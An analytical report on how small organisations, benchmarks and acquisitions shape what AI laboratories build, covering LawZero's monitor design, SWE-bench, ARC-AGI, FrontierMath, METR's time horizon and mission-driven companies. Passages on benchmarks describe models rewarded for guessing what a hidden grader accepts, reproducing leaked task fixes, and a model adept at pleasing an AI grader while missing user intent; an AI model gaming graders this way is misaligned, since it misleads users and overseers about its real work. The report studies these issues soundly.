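Some small organisations build a working system to prove that a different design is possible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors, to develop a system he calls "Scientist AI". It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would propose explanations for what the system observes, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could assist people, for example by telling an official how likely each flood estimate is to be right. It could also monitor an AI agent and block any action that was too likely to cause harm.

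At its launch, LawZero had a research plan rather than a product, and no frontier laboratory seems to have adopted the design since. Laboratories would probably find it easier to adopt the system as a guard, because they could add it without giving up their agents. But LawZero would still have to show that the system catches more than their existing monitors without being too expensive. A laboratory that adopted it might use the extra safety to give its agents more freedom.

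AI-written Community Notes have gone further. The social network X shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. In July 2025 it began to let outside developers' AI systems write these notes, while people still rated them. Soham De and colleagues found that for 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note won enough support to appear. In their experiment, an AI system combined existing notes into new ones, and participants preferred its version to the best human note about 75% of the time.

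This is a good precedent for augmentation because the AI system drafts and people decide, but only the human part has clearly spread. In 2025, while ending its professional fact-checking programme in the United States, Meta adopted a similar rating system that relied on volunteers, who were cheaper than professionals and, at the time, politically safer.

### Whether laboratories adopt only what suits them

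A sceptic would say these cases show that laboratories adopt ideas that are cheap or good for their reputation, and drop them when that changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, claimed after Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 that he had been right to call it empty. In the discussion under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so beforehand. The rewrite removed the promise to pause, which was potentially the most expensive part of the policy. DeepSeek rejected step-by-step grading because of the resources it required, and OpenAI gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

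The classifiers are the best evidence on the other side. They take up staff time and annoy paying customers, yet Anthropic kept them when it could have weakened them along with the promise to pause. A sceptic can rightly answer that a terrorist attack planned with Claude would ruin the company. But almost any safety measure protects a company from some disaster, so a rule that counts such protection would fit any measure and couldn't predict which ones a laboratory will keep. A sharper prediction is that a laboratory will drop a practice once it harms the business more than it helps by preventing lawsuits, new laws or bad publicity. The promise to pause fits this prediction. The classifiers don't clearly contradict it, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much they harm its business.

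Even if the sceptic is mostly right, small organisations can still have an effect by making good practices easier for laboratories to adopt. Karnofsky says he aims for as much risk reduction as possible per unit of "business pain". A nonprofit that developed a classifier with fewer false alarms would make it easier for every laboratory to keep one in use. People who want more augmentation tools could take the same approach. A laboratory is unlikely to make its agents less autonomous because a nonprofit asks it to. But it might have them list the assumptions behind each recommendation if someone else had already worked out how to do this well and shown that customers liked it.

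## How benchmarks from small groups influence what laboratories build

A small organisation can also influence laboratories by publishing a test they want to do well on. Four of the best-known AI tests came from small groups: SWE-bench from researchers at Princeton University, ARC-AGI from the ARC Prize Foundation, FrontierMath from Epoch AI, and the time horizon from METR. Laboratories have quoted results from these tests at launches, paid for one test, and argued in public about their scores. But all four measure what an AI system can do without help, so they may have encouraged work on autonomous agents more than on augmentation tools.

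### From a score to a product

SWE-bench is the clearest example of how a test gains influence. Each task gives a model the description of a real software problem and a copy of the code from before the fix. The model edits the code, and a computer grades the result by running hidden tests that check that the problem is fixed and nothing else has broken.

An automatically marked benchmark turns a vague quality, such as being good at programming, into a number that a laboratory can compare across models. Engineers can try many changes to the training, the prompts and the surrounding software, and keep those that raise the score. Because the marking is automatic, tasks in the same format can also become training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Buyers and journalists rank models by their published scores,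 so a few more points can be worth money. Forethought, which advises small groups to build evaluations for the tools they want, thinks training on automatically marked tasks matters more than competition for higher scores.

The training step is easy to document for SWE-bench. The academic group that created the benchmark also trained its own model, SWE-Llama, for the task. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes training small models to do the same job. Within two years of SWE-bench's release, the Chinese company ByteDance extended the format to seven programming languages with *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025). ByteDance also released 4,723 tasks in this format for reinforcement learning, nearly three times as many as Multi-SWE-bench itself contains.

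### Measuring a direction or changing it

A benchmark can become famous without changing what laboratories build. Scores on any good test rise as models improve in general, so rising scores alone don't show that the benchmark had an influence. The best way to check is to compare them with scores on a private test of the same ability, which laboratories can't see and so can't aim at.

| After the benchmark comes out | Likeliest explanation |
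|---|---|
| Public and private scores keep rising at the old rate | The benchmark only measures progress |
| The public score rises much faster than the private one | Laboratories trained for the format |
| Both scores speed up, and other abilities don't | The benchmark may have changed the direction of work |

Even the last pattern could have another cause, such as new demand from customers. A dated internal plan showing that a laboratory moved staff or computing power because of a score would be stronger evidence. A laboratory's use of a measure is only weak evidence that the measure influenced its work. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic evidently finds Epoch's method useful, but a company can track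 its overall progress without changing what it builds.

### SWE-bench

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released *SWE-bench* in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. OpenAI then had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. The top score on that set had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By then, laboratories routinely reported their SWE-bench Verified scores when they released models, and OpenAI also used the benchmark to track dangerous capabilities under its own safety rules.

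OpenAI paid to repair SWE-bench, so the test clearly mattered to the company. It is less clear that SWE-bench changed the direction of AI, because companies were already selling coding assistants in 2023 and someone else would probably have written a similar test before long. It may have had more effect on how those assistants were designed, because it defined the job as fixing a problem alone rather than helping a programmer to fix one.

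### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. They asked a system to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People with no preparation solved all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level,

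score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 10 actions on a level and a model takes 100, the model scores 1% for the level, so trial and error earns almost no credit.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it remembers between moves.

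| When reported | Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

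OpenAI cared enough about its low official score to contest it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's kept it and summarised old moves when the history grew too long. The scores of 7.8% and 38.3% differ nearly fivefold, but OpenAI claims only to have tripled its score, so the two figures probably don't come from the same games.

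The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the test. Five weeks after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for two harnesses, one of which preserves the model's reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's launch announcement used the higher score and quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt. So a small foundation got a laboratory's attention, and the laboratory's complaints probably affected how the foundation tests models.

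Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, allows a rough comparison with ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored about ten points higher than Anthropic's earlier Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, but only tied with Fable 5 on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, yet did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Kamradt replied that one odd game proves little, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The most likely explanation is that it did some training aimed at ARC-AGI-3 and that part of the benefit carried over to other puzzles.

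### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Some of the problems would take a specialist days, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of the collection. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

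OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch and later co-founded Mechanize, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Epoch held back a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

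No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. But a company that can read the questions can use them to choose which methods to work on, even if it never trains on the answers, and OpenAI's rivals did not have this advantage. FrontierMath is also a weak example of a small group steering a laboratory, because OpenAI already wanted a hard mathematics test and paid Epoch to produce one.

Later models did much better on the original problems. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder section, Tier 4, where the best score was about 5% at first.

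### METR's time horizon

METR's measure, first published in March 2025, expresses ability as a length of time. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model completes a third of the tasks that are twice that long.

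Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes when METR introduced the measure. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could measure reliably. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced longer tasks.

METR's trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,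 2026), using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This measure probably affects what people expect more than what engineers do. Forecasters extrapolate from it, and their forecasts may persuade investors or regulators to act. Those forecasts may be too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than the chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. This is an important check on the forecasts, but employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate.

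### Saturation, leaks and broken questions

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identification number. Anyone can download the tasks, and laboratories collect training data from the websites that host them.

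Many tasks were also faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that weren't in the description. These roughly 82 flawed tasks made up 16% of the whole set. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the leading model was already close to that. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

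OpenAI competes on these tests, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but it later had to withdraw its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. SWE-bench Pro had fewer leaks than the earlier benchmark, but it did less to fix the problem of broken tasks.

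Errors like these can do harm beyond a misleading score. When a laboratory trains a model on similar tasks, it rewards the model for guessing what a hidden grader will accept, even if the customer asked for something else.

A score can also rise because people have put their own knowledge into the harness, the software around the model. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

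Several remedies partly help. ARC Prize keeps the games behind its official scores private and replaces the whole test when models master it. AI systems can now search for broken questions cheaply. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing.

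A funder has to keep paying for new benchmarks, because one that lasts eight months needs a successor in preparation on the day it comes out. Saturation is less of a problem, though, when a benchmark is meant to steer development than when it is meant to measure progress. A test published to get laboratories to build an ability has succeeded if they build it, provided that high scores reflect that ability.

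### Tests of work done alone

The SWE-bench researchers said that progress on their test would bring greater autonomy, among other things. ARC Prize has also moved toward testing autonomy. Its *Leaderboard* page describes the first two versions of its benchmark as tests of passive intelligence and ARC-AGI-3 as a challenge for agents. FrontierMath gives no credit for helping a mathematician. A longer time horizon means, by definition, that a system can do more by itself.

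Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were too vague to have a single right answer. A programmer given one at work would ask a colleague what it meant, but a model taking the test can't ask anyone. OpenAI removed the vague tasks, which made the scores fairer but also took out many of the cases where the right thing to do would have been to ask a person. As a result, knowing when to ask doesn't improve a model's score on the remaining tasks.

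The small groups most likely made agents arrive somewhat sooner, though the evidence doesn't prove that they caused the rush towards them. They made progress on work that AI does unaided easy to see, and SWE-bench also made that work easy to train for, while nobody did the same for AI that assists people. But laboratories had strong commercial reasons to build agents, and METR wanted to warn people about autonomy, not to promote it.

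METR's November update moved towards tasks that computers can't grade. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tests like these encourage laboratories to improve models' judgment, which augmentation tools also need, but they don't measure whether a person makes better decisions with a model's help.

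### Testing a person and an AI together

In 2025, the economists Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. According to *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built from real freelance jobs, they argue that such tests would measure how much an AI system adds to a person's abilities.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for programming. Its 45 task templates combine vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, which make the work hard for a model, with a lot of tedious coding, which makes it slow for a person. The researchers kept a template only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its versions and leading models solved at most 10% each. Then 45 experienced programmers worked both with and without an AI assistant, so each served as their own comparison. AI alone passed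 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%.

AI alone scored very low largely because of how the researchers chose the tasks, so the score doesn't show that AI usually needs a person. That choice also limits how long the test will be useful, because a stronger model may solve the same tasks alone. The comparison between people with and without AI is more informative, but it is noisy. The percentages fit 17 and 28 successes in 90 attempts, or two tasks per person in each condition. If every attempt were independent, the gain of about 12 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The margin should be somewhat narrower because each person worked both with and without AI.

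Suppose a laboratory wanted to know whether a new assistant raises people's pass rate on a set of tasks from 31% to 36%. It would need about 1,400 attempts with the old assistant and 1,400 with the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each attempt took an hour and cost $100, the comparison would cost $280,000, whereas running GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness cost about $26,000. The human study would also take months to organise, and people can't repeat a task without remembering the answer. An engineer therefore couldn't use it to compare 50 versions of a model in a week, and that kind of rapid comparison gave SWE-bench much of its influence.

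Asking users whether a tool helped is cheaper but unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Luo and colleagues cite other studies of programmers that found gains of 15% to 30%. The effect seems to depend heavily on who takes part and what they work on.

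Laboratories don't seem to quote centaur tests, which measure people working with AI, when they launch a model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2. CentaurEval isn't one of them, and none of the nine sounds like a centaur test from its name. Some modern benchmarks do involve people, but only to write the tasks or mark the answers.

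There may still be demand for such a benchmark. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Sam Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritize this. A laboratory with that aim needs a way to measure its progress.

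A small group could offer a cheap automatic test and use people only to check that it measures the right thing. For the flood-barrier tool, it might collect 200 old briefings and plant an error in half of them, such as a flood estimate that leaves out the last decade's storms. The score would be the share of planted errors the tool points out to the official minus the share of sound briefings it wrongly flags, so a tool that flagged everything would score zero. The group would keep most of the briefings private and disclose any laboratory funding at the start.

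The group would then give a panel of officials several tools with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones led to better decisions. If they did, laboratories would have a score they could work on every day, and raising it should help officials make better decisions. If they didn't, the group would need to change the test before anyone trained a model on it.

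## What happens when large firms buy, copy or outgrow mission-driven companies

A mission-driven company with a good product is in a riskier position than a small group with a benchmark. The group keeps its benchmark when a laboratory starts using it, but a larger firm can buy the company, hire its staff or offer the same function to its own customers.

| What the large firm does | Product | Staff | Users | Mission |
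|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acquisition: buys the company | The buyer can develop, merge or close it | Most move to the buyer | Keep the product for as long as the buyer does | Up to the buyer, unless the contract protects it |
| Acqui-hire: makes a deal mainly to obtain the staff | Often closes | Founders and chosen engineers move | Have to find a replacement | Survives only in what the staff do next |
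| Licence-and-hire: pays to use the technology and hires most of the team | Stays with a much smaller company | Most leave | Keep a product that few people are left to improve | Stays in the company's charter, without most of the people who pursued it |
| Feature cloning: builds the same function itself | Continues against a cheaper or free rival | Stay, at least at first | Can choose between the two | The company keeps it, but the copy may ignore it |

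A licence-and-hire deal is a kind of acqui-hire that leaves a working company behind. Only a full acquisition transfers the company itself, so a government can block or reverse it much more easily than it could order engineers back to a former employer. In April 2026, China forced Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of autonomous agents, according to Best Practice AI's *China Blocks Meta, Microsoft Frees OpenAI, and Big Tech Faces AI Reckoning* (2026).

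### Spreading an idea or ending an alternative

One argument for these deals is that they can bring an idea to far more people. A tool with 50,000 users can reach hundreds of millions as part of a popular chatbot, so a builder who mainly wanted the idea to spread has succeeded, even if the company no longer exists. The argument against them is that people can no longer get something the company offered and the large firms didn't.

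Suppose a laboratory buys the company behind the flood-barrier tool. A year later, anyone can check whether ministries can still get the tool, whether a founder still runs it, and whether it still lets the official choose between the two flood estimates. The last check is the most informative, because if the laboratory's chatbot now picks an estimate and writes the submission, officials have lost the alternative that left the choice to them, even though more people than ever may be using the team's work. The company's finances before the sale also matter. If it had only three months' money left, the tool would probably have shut down without the deal.

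### Killer acquisitions

The best evidence that buyers sometimes close products on purpose comes from the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2020) tracked experimental drugs after another company bought them. The development rate was 23.4% lower when the buyer already had an overlapping drug, meaning one that worked in the same way in the same area of medicine. The gap appeared mainly in markets with little present or future competition, where the buyer had the most profit to protect.

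The published version, *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were "killer acquisitions", which buyers made to stop a future rival. The lower figure attributes the whole 23.4% shortfall to this motive in the roughly 23% of deals where the drugs overlapped:

0.234 × 0.227 ≈ 0.053.

That comes to about 50 deals a year. A disproportionate number were just below the size at which antitrust authorities take a closer look. The Smith School of Business describes the case of Questcor, which sold an expensive hormone drug called Acthar. Questcor bought the rights to a synthetic alternative and stopped its development in the United States, and the price of Acthar kept rising.

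The 5% to 7% figure probably doesn't carry over to AI. A drug company that buys a molecule usually gets the patent too, so nobody else can make it, but an AI laboratory that buys a research assistant and shuts it down can't stop another team from building a similar one on a rival's model. AI laboratories also compete fiercely, so one that shut down a popular tool would lose the tool's customers to its rivals.

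Closing an acquired product is also weak evidence that the buyer wanted to eliminate a competitor. The economists Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch studied 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers closed most of the products, usually because they wanted the technology or the people, and only one deal looked like a possible killer acquisition. Users lose the product whatever the motive, though the motive matters to antitrust authorities.

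Large firms can also weaken start-ups that they never buy. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that venture capital for similar start-ups fell by more than 40% in the three years after Facebook or Google made a very large software acquisition. They argue that customers don't bother to learn a new product if they expect the dominant platform to absorb it soon, which makes the start-up worth less and keeps investors away. But the result depends on a handful of deals. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer examined several hundred acquisitions by the largest technology firms and found a temporary rise in venture funding, perhaps because each sale showed investors a way to get their money back.

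The part of this explanation about customers applies quite well to AI. A ministry that expects its chatbot to be able to compare flood estimates next year has little reason to buy and learn a separate tool this year.

### Elicit and the chatbots' research functions

Elicit, an assistant for reviewing scientific papers, faced this kind of competition. It began at Ought, the nonprofit that wanted developers to supervise AI systems' reasoning steps. Ought built a product because its approach needed people who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to apply it to. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit (Ought, 2023). Most of Ought's staff moved there. The new company raised $9 million from investors led by Fifty Years, according to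 Data Phoenix.

In December 2024, Google added a function called Deep Research to its Gemini chatbot, which searches for sources and summarises them. OpenAI released one with the same name in February 2025. This is an obvious use for a language model, so neither company needed to copy Elicit to think of it. Elicit stayed in business despite the competition and raised another $22 million in the same month as OpenAI's release.

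The large firms' versions reached far more people, but they work differently. OpenAI introduced its version as an agent. The user types a question, may answer a few follow-up questions, and then waits for a finished report with citations. Elicit arranges papers in a table, and the researcher decides which to include and what information to take from each. Automated help with research has spread widely, but mostly in a form that resembles the flood-barrier agent. People who want to make the choices themselves can still use Elicit, but only as long as enough of them pay for it.

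### Humanloop and Inflection

Humanloop was more a niche builder than a mission-driven company. It began in 2020 as a spin-out from University College London and sold software that businesses used to test and compare language models. Data Phoenix reported that it had raised $7.91 million and had customers such as Duolingo.

In July 2025, Humanloop emailed customers that it had begun "a process to be acquired" and would close its platform on 8 September (text posted by BillinghamJ in *Tell HN*). On 13 August, Humanloop announced that its team was joining Anthropic. The three founders and around a dozen engineers made the move (Bowden, 2025, *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*). Humanloop (2025) warned customers that they would permanently lose access to any data they hadn't exported by the closing date. It called the deal "our acquisition", but Anthropic said it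 had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property (City AM, *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*).

Humanloop's product ended, and its team lost its independence by joining Anthropic. Businesses had used Humanloop to compare models, and the team can't offer a neutral comparison while working for a company that makes some of them. Anthropic expected the team's expertise to help with safety and tooling. It may have, but outsiders can't see what the team has done since. Other companies sold similar software, so most customers probably lost little more than a few weeks to the move. The investors may have done worse. BusinessCloud quotes one executive who said that investors in AI start-ups "now own an empty shell", and another who expected such deals to make it harder for founders to raise money.

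Inflection AI's investors did better from a licence-and-hire deal. Inflection was a public benefit corporation whose chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a kind and supportive companion. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay investors. Inflection kept Pi online but turned to selling AI to businesses.

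When Microsoft redesigned its Copilot chatbot that October under Suleyman, reviewers noticed that it had become warmer and more like Pi. One of Inflection's founders was now in charge of a much more widely used product, but the company had lost most of the people who could have developed Pi further. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation couldn't prevent their departure, because it bound the company and not the people who worked there.

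### Two companies founded to keep people involved

Investors have put large sums into companies promising AI that works with people. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Humans& raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in January 2026, when it was three months old and had about 20 employees. Together, the two companies raised about 11 times the estimated total of philanthropic grants for AI safety in 2025. Famous researchers, at least, can clearly attract private money for this kind of AI.

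Humans& had no clear product when it raised the money. Folha de Pernambuco's *Conheça startup de IA que vale US$ 4,5 bi* describes a plan for software that helps people collaborate, something like a messaging app with AI. Felicis, one of its investors, called the company a "human-centric frontier lab". Since then, little evidence has appeared about whether customers want what it is building, so the company may well have kept its aim through 2026 without having to test it commercially.

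Thinking Machines is easier to assess because it has released more. In May 2026 it previewed models that listen, watch and speak at the same time, so a person can interrupt and correct them as they work. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (2026) argues that people get pushed out of work because "the interface has no room for them", not because the work doesn't need them. In July the company said its mission was to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". The same month it released Inkling, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone could download and adjust. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) links the release to that mission because people can make the model their own, but it also promotes the model's skill at agentic coding.

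The next model, Inkling 2 Small, came out in November and went further towards autonomy. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company trained it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and highlighted its ability to do longer tasks by itself. It can't process audio, and the company admits that it isn't fully optimised for conversation. These are odd weaknesses for a company that wants people and AI to talk as they work, although it may be developing its interactive models separately.

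The company hasn't contradicted its stated aim, which never ruled out automation. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* accepts that a machine should do whatever it can do reliably alone. It objects to a few laboratories training one model for everyone. It argues that a company that sells customisation has better incentives because it earns more when its customers' own knowledge is valuable, whereas a laboratory that sells every customer the same model gains by absorbing what makes each of them distinctive. Those incentives may protect the customers' companies, but they don't protect the employees, because a firm could train a model on what its staff know and then use it to replace them.

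The November model is only weak evidence that customers prefer agents. Computers can grade code automatically, so coding is an easy skill to train whatever the company's long-term plan. Unger and Narayanan write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026) that a "small but growing" number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. They want this trend to continue, but they still describe it as a minority position. Some investors expect a market for collaborative AI, but only renewals and repeat purchases would show that it exists, and neither company seems to have published those figures.

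Larger firms also tried to absorb Thinking Machines. Meta reportedly offered to buy it in 2025. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch then left for Meta that October (Ha, 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch heads to Meta*). In January 2026, OpenAI hired the company's technology chief, Barret Zoph, and two other researchers (Drew, *Thinking Machines' Personnel Shake-Up*). According to daily.dev, seven founding members went to Meta. But Thinking Machines also hired senior people from Meta, made one of them, Soumith Chintala, its new technology chief, and grew to around 140 staff. A niche builder with a $2 million grant would probably not survive losing that many founders.

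Thinking Machines also recently absorbed the smaller Workshop Labs, which Luke Drago co-founded to build AI aligned with individual users. Drago now works at Thinking Machines, according to MATS's *Luke Drago*. The two companies have similar aims, and Thinking Machines' mission statement cites Drago's writing. Selling to a larger company that shares the builder's aim may be the safest kind of absorption, but continuing to pursue that aim then depends on the larger company staying independent.

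### Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, grew without being bought, from a small breakaway in 2021 into a listed company worth about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. If a mission-driven company can change an industry by succeeding in it, Anthropic should be the best example.

Its defenders can point to the practices it helped spread, such as scaling policies, and to the access it gives outside evaluators. They can also argue that unless a safety-minded company sells leading models, it will have no say in how the industry develops and no frontier models to study.

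Critics can read the same history as gradual surrender. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided not to release it then. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023. By 2026 it was dropping its promise to pause because competitors were moving ahead. Andi Peng, a former Anthropic researcher who co-founded Humans&, says the company loved to point out that its models could work alone for 8, 24 or even 50 hours. Anthropic also gave investors another lab to fund, which probably intensified competition.

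Both accounts are partly right, because they concern different kinds of change. Anthropic had some effect on how laboratories test their models and report risks. There is little sign that it moved the industry from agents towards augmentation tools, and its success with coding agents probably pushed it further towards agents. That was consistent with its charter, since neither the original nor the later wording of its public benefit rules out automating every job. The 2021 incorporation document, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later documents refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

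Nobody knows what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and pushed for the same policies there, with less public credit and perhaps less success. Its growth shows that a company with a mission can compete at the frontier. But it did so by selling what customers already wanted, so its example is little help to a builder whose product has little market demand.

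### Protecting a mission

Public benefit status is the easiest protection to obtain and one of the weakest. In Delaware, where many American companies register, it requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against the stated benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. By default, a majority of the voting shares can also remove the status. A precise purpose, such as "tools that leave the final decision to a person", would give directors and judges more to check than "the benefit of humanity", which hardly rules anything out.

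Control over the board offers more protection. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors and the founders' special share make an unwanted takeover very difficult, but neither stopped the company from dropping its promise to pause. Legal control also gives a board little power if employees can leave together for a richer employer, as OpenAI's nonprofit board learned when it dismissed Sam Altman.

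Releasing the software or the model openly protects users better than it protects the company. If Humanloop had published its platform under an open licence, customers could have kept running it on their own computers. Nobody can take back copies that people already have. But large firms can also use the code for free, and anyone can turn an open model into an autonomous agent. Somebody also has to maintain the software, and a model nobody updates may be obsolete within a year.

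The terms of a sale can preserve some of the value for the original purpose. Ought left the decision to sell Elicit's intellectual property to three board members who had no stake in the new company, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's paper on speeding up useful applications. Ought also obtained an independent valuation and kept shares in Elicit, so it can profit if Elicit succeeds. These terms protected the charity's money and transferred the mission in writing, but they can't guarantee how Elicit will design its product in five years.

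Funders could ask for a grant clause that applies whenever the product closes or most of the technical staff leave for one employer. The builder would then have to publish the code that the grant paid for, let users export their data, and keep the service running for, say, six months. A clause that applied only if someone bought the company wouldn't have covered Humanloop, because Anthropic said it hadn't bought anything. The broader terms would make the company slightly less attractive to buyers, and some founders would refuse the money. Regulators have also begun to look beyond whether a deal is formally a purchase. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team could count as a merger, though it then cleared the deal because it expected little harm to competition.

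## Promising to buy tools that the market neglects

Many mission-driven companies change course or sell the business because too few customers will pay for what they make. A funder can address this directly by promising to buy the product or to add to what other buyers pay.

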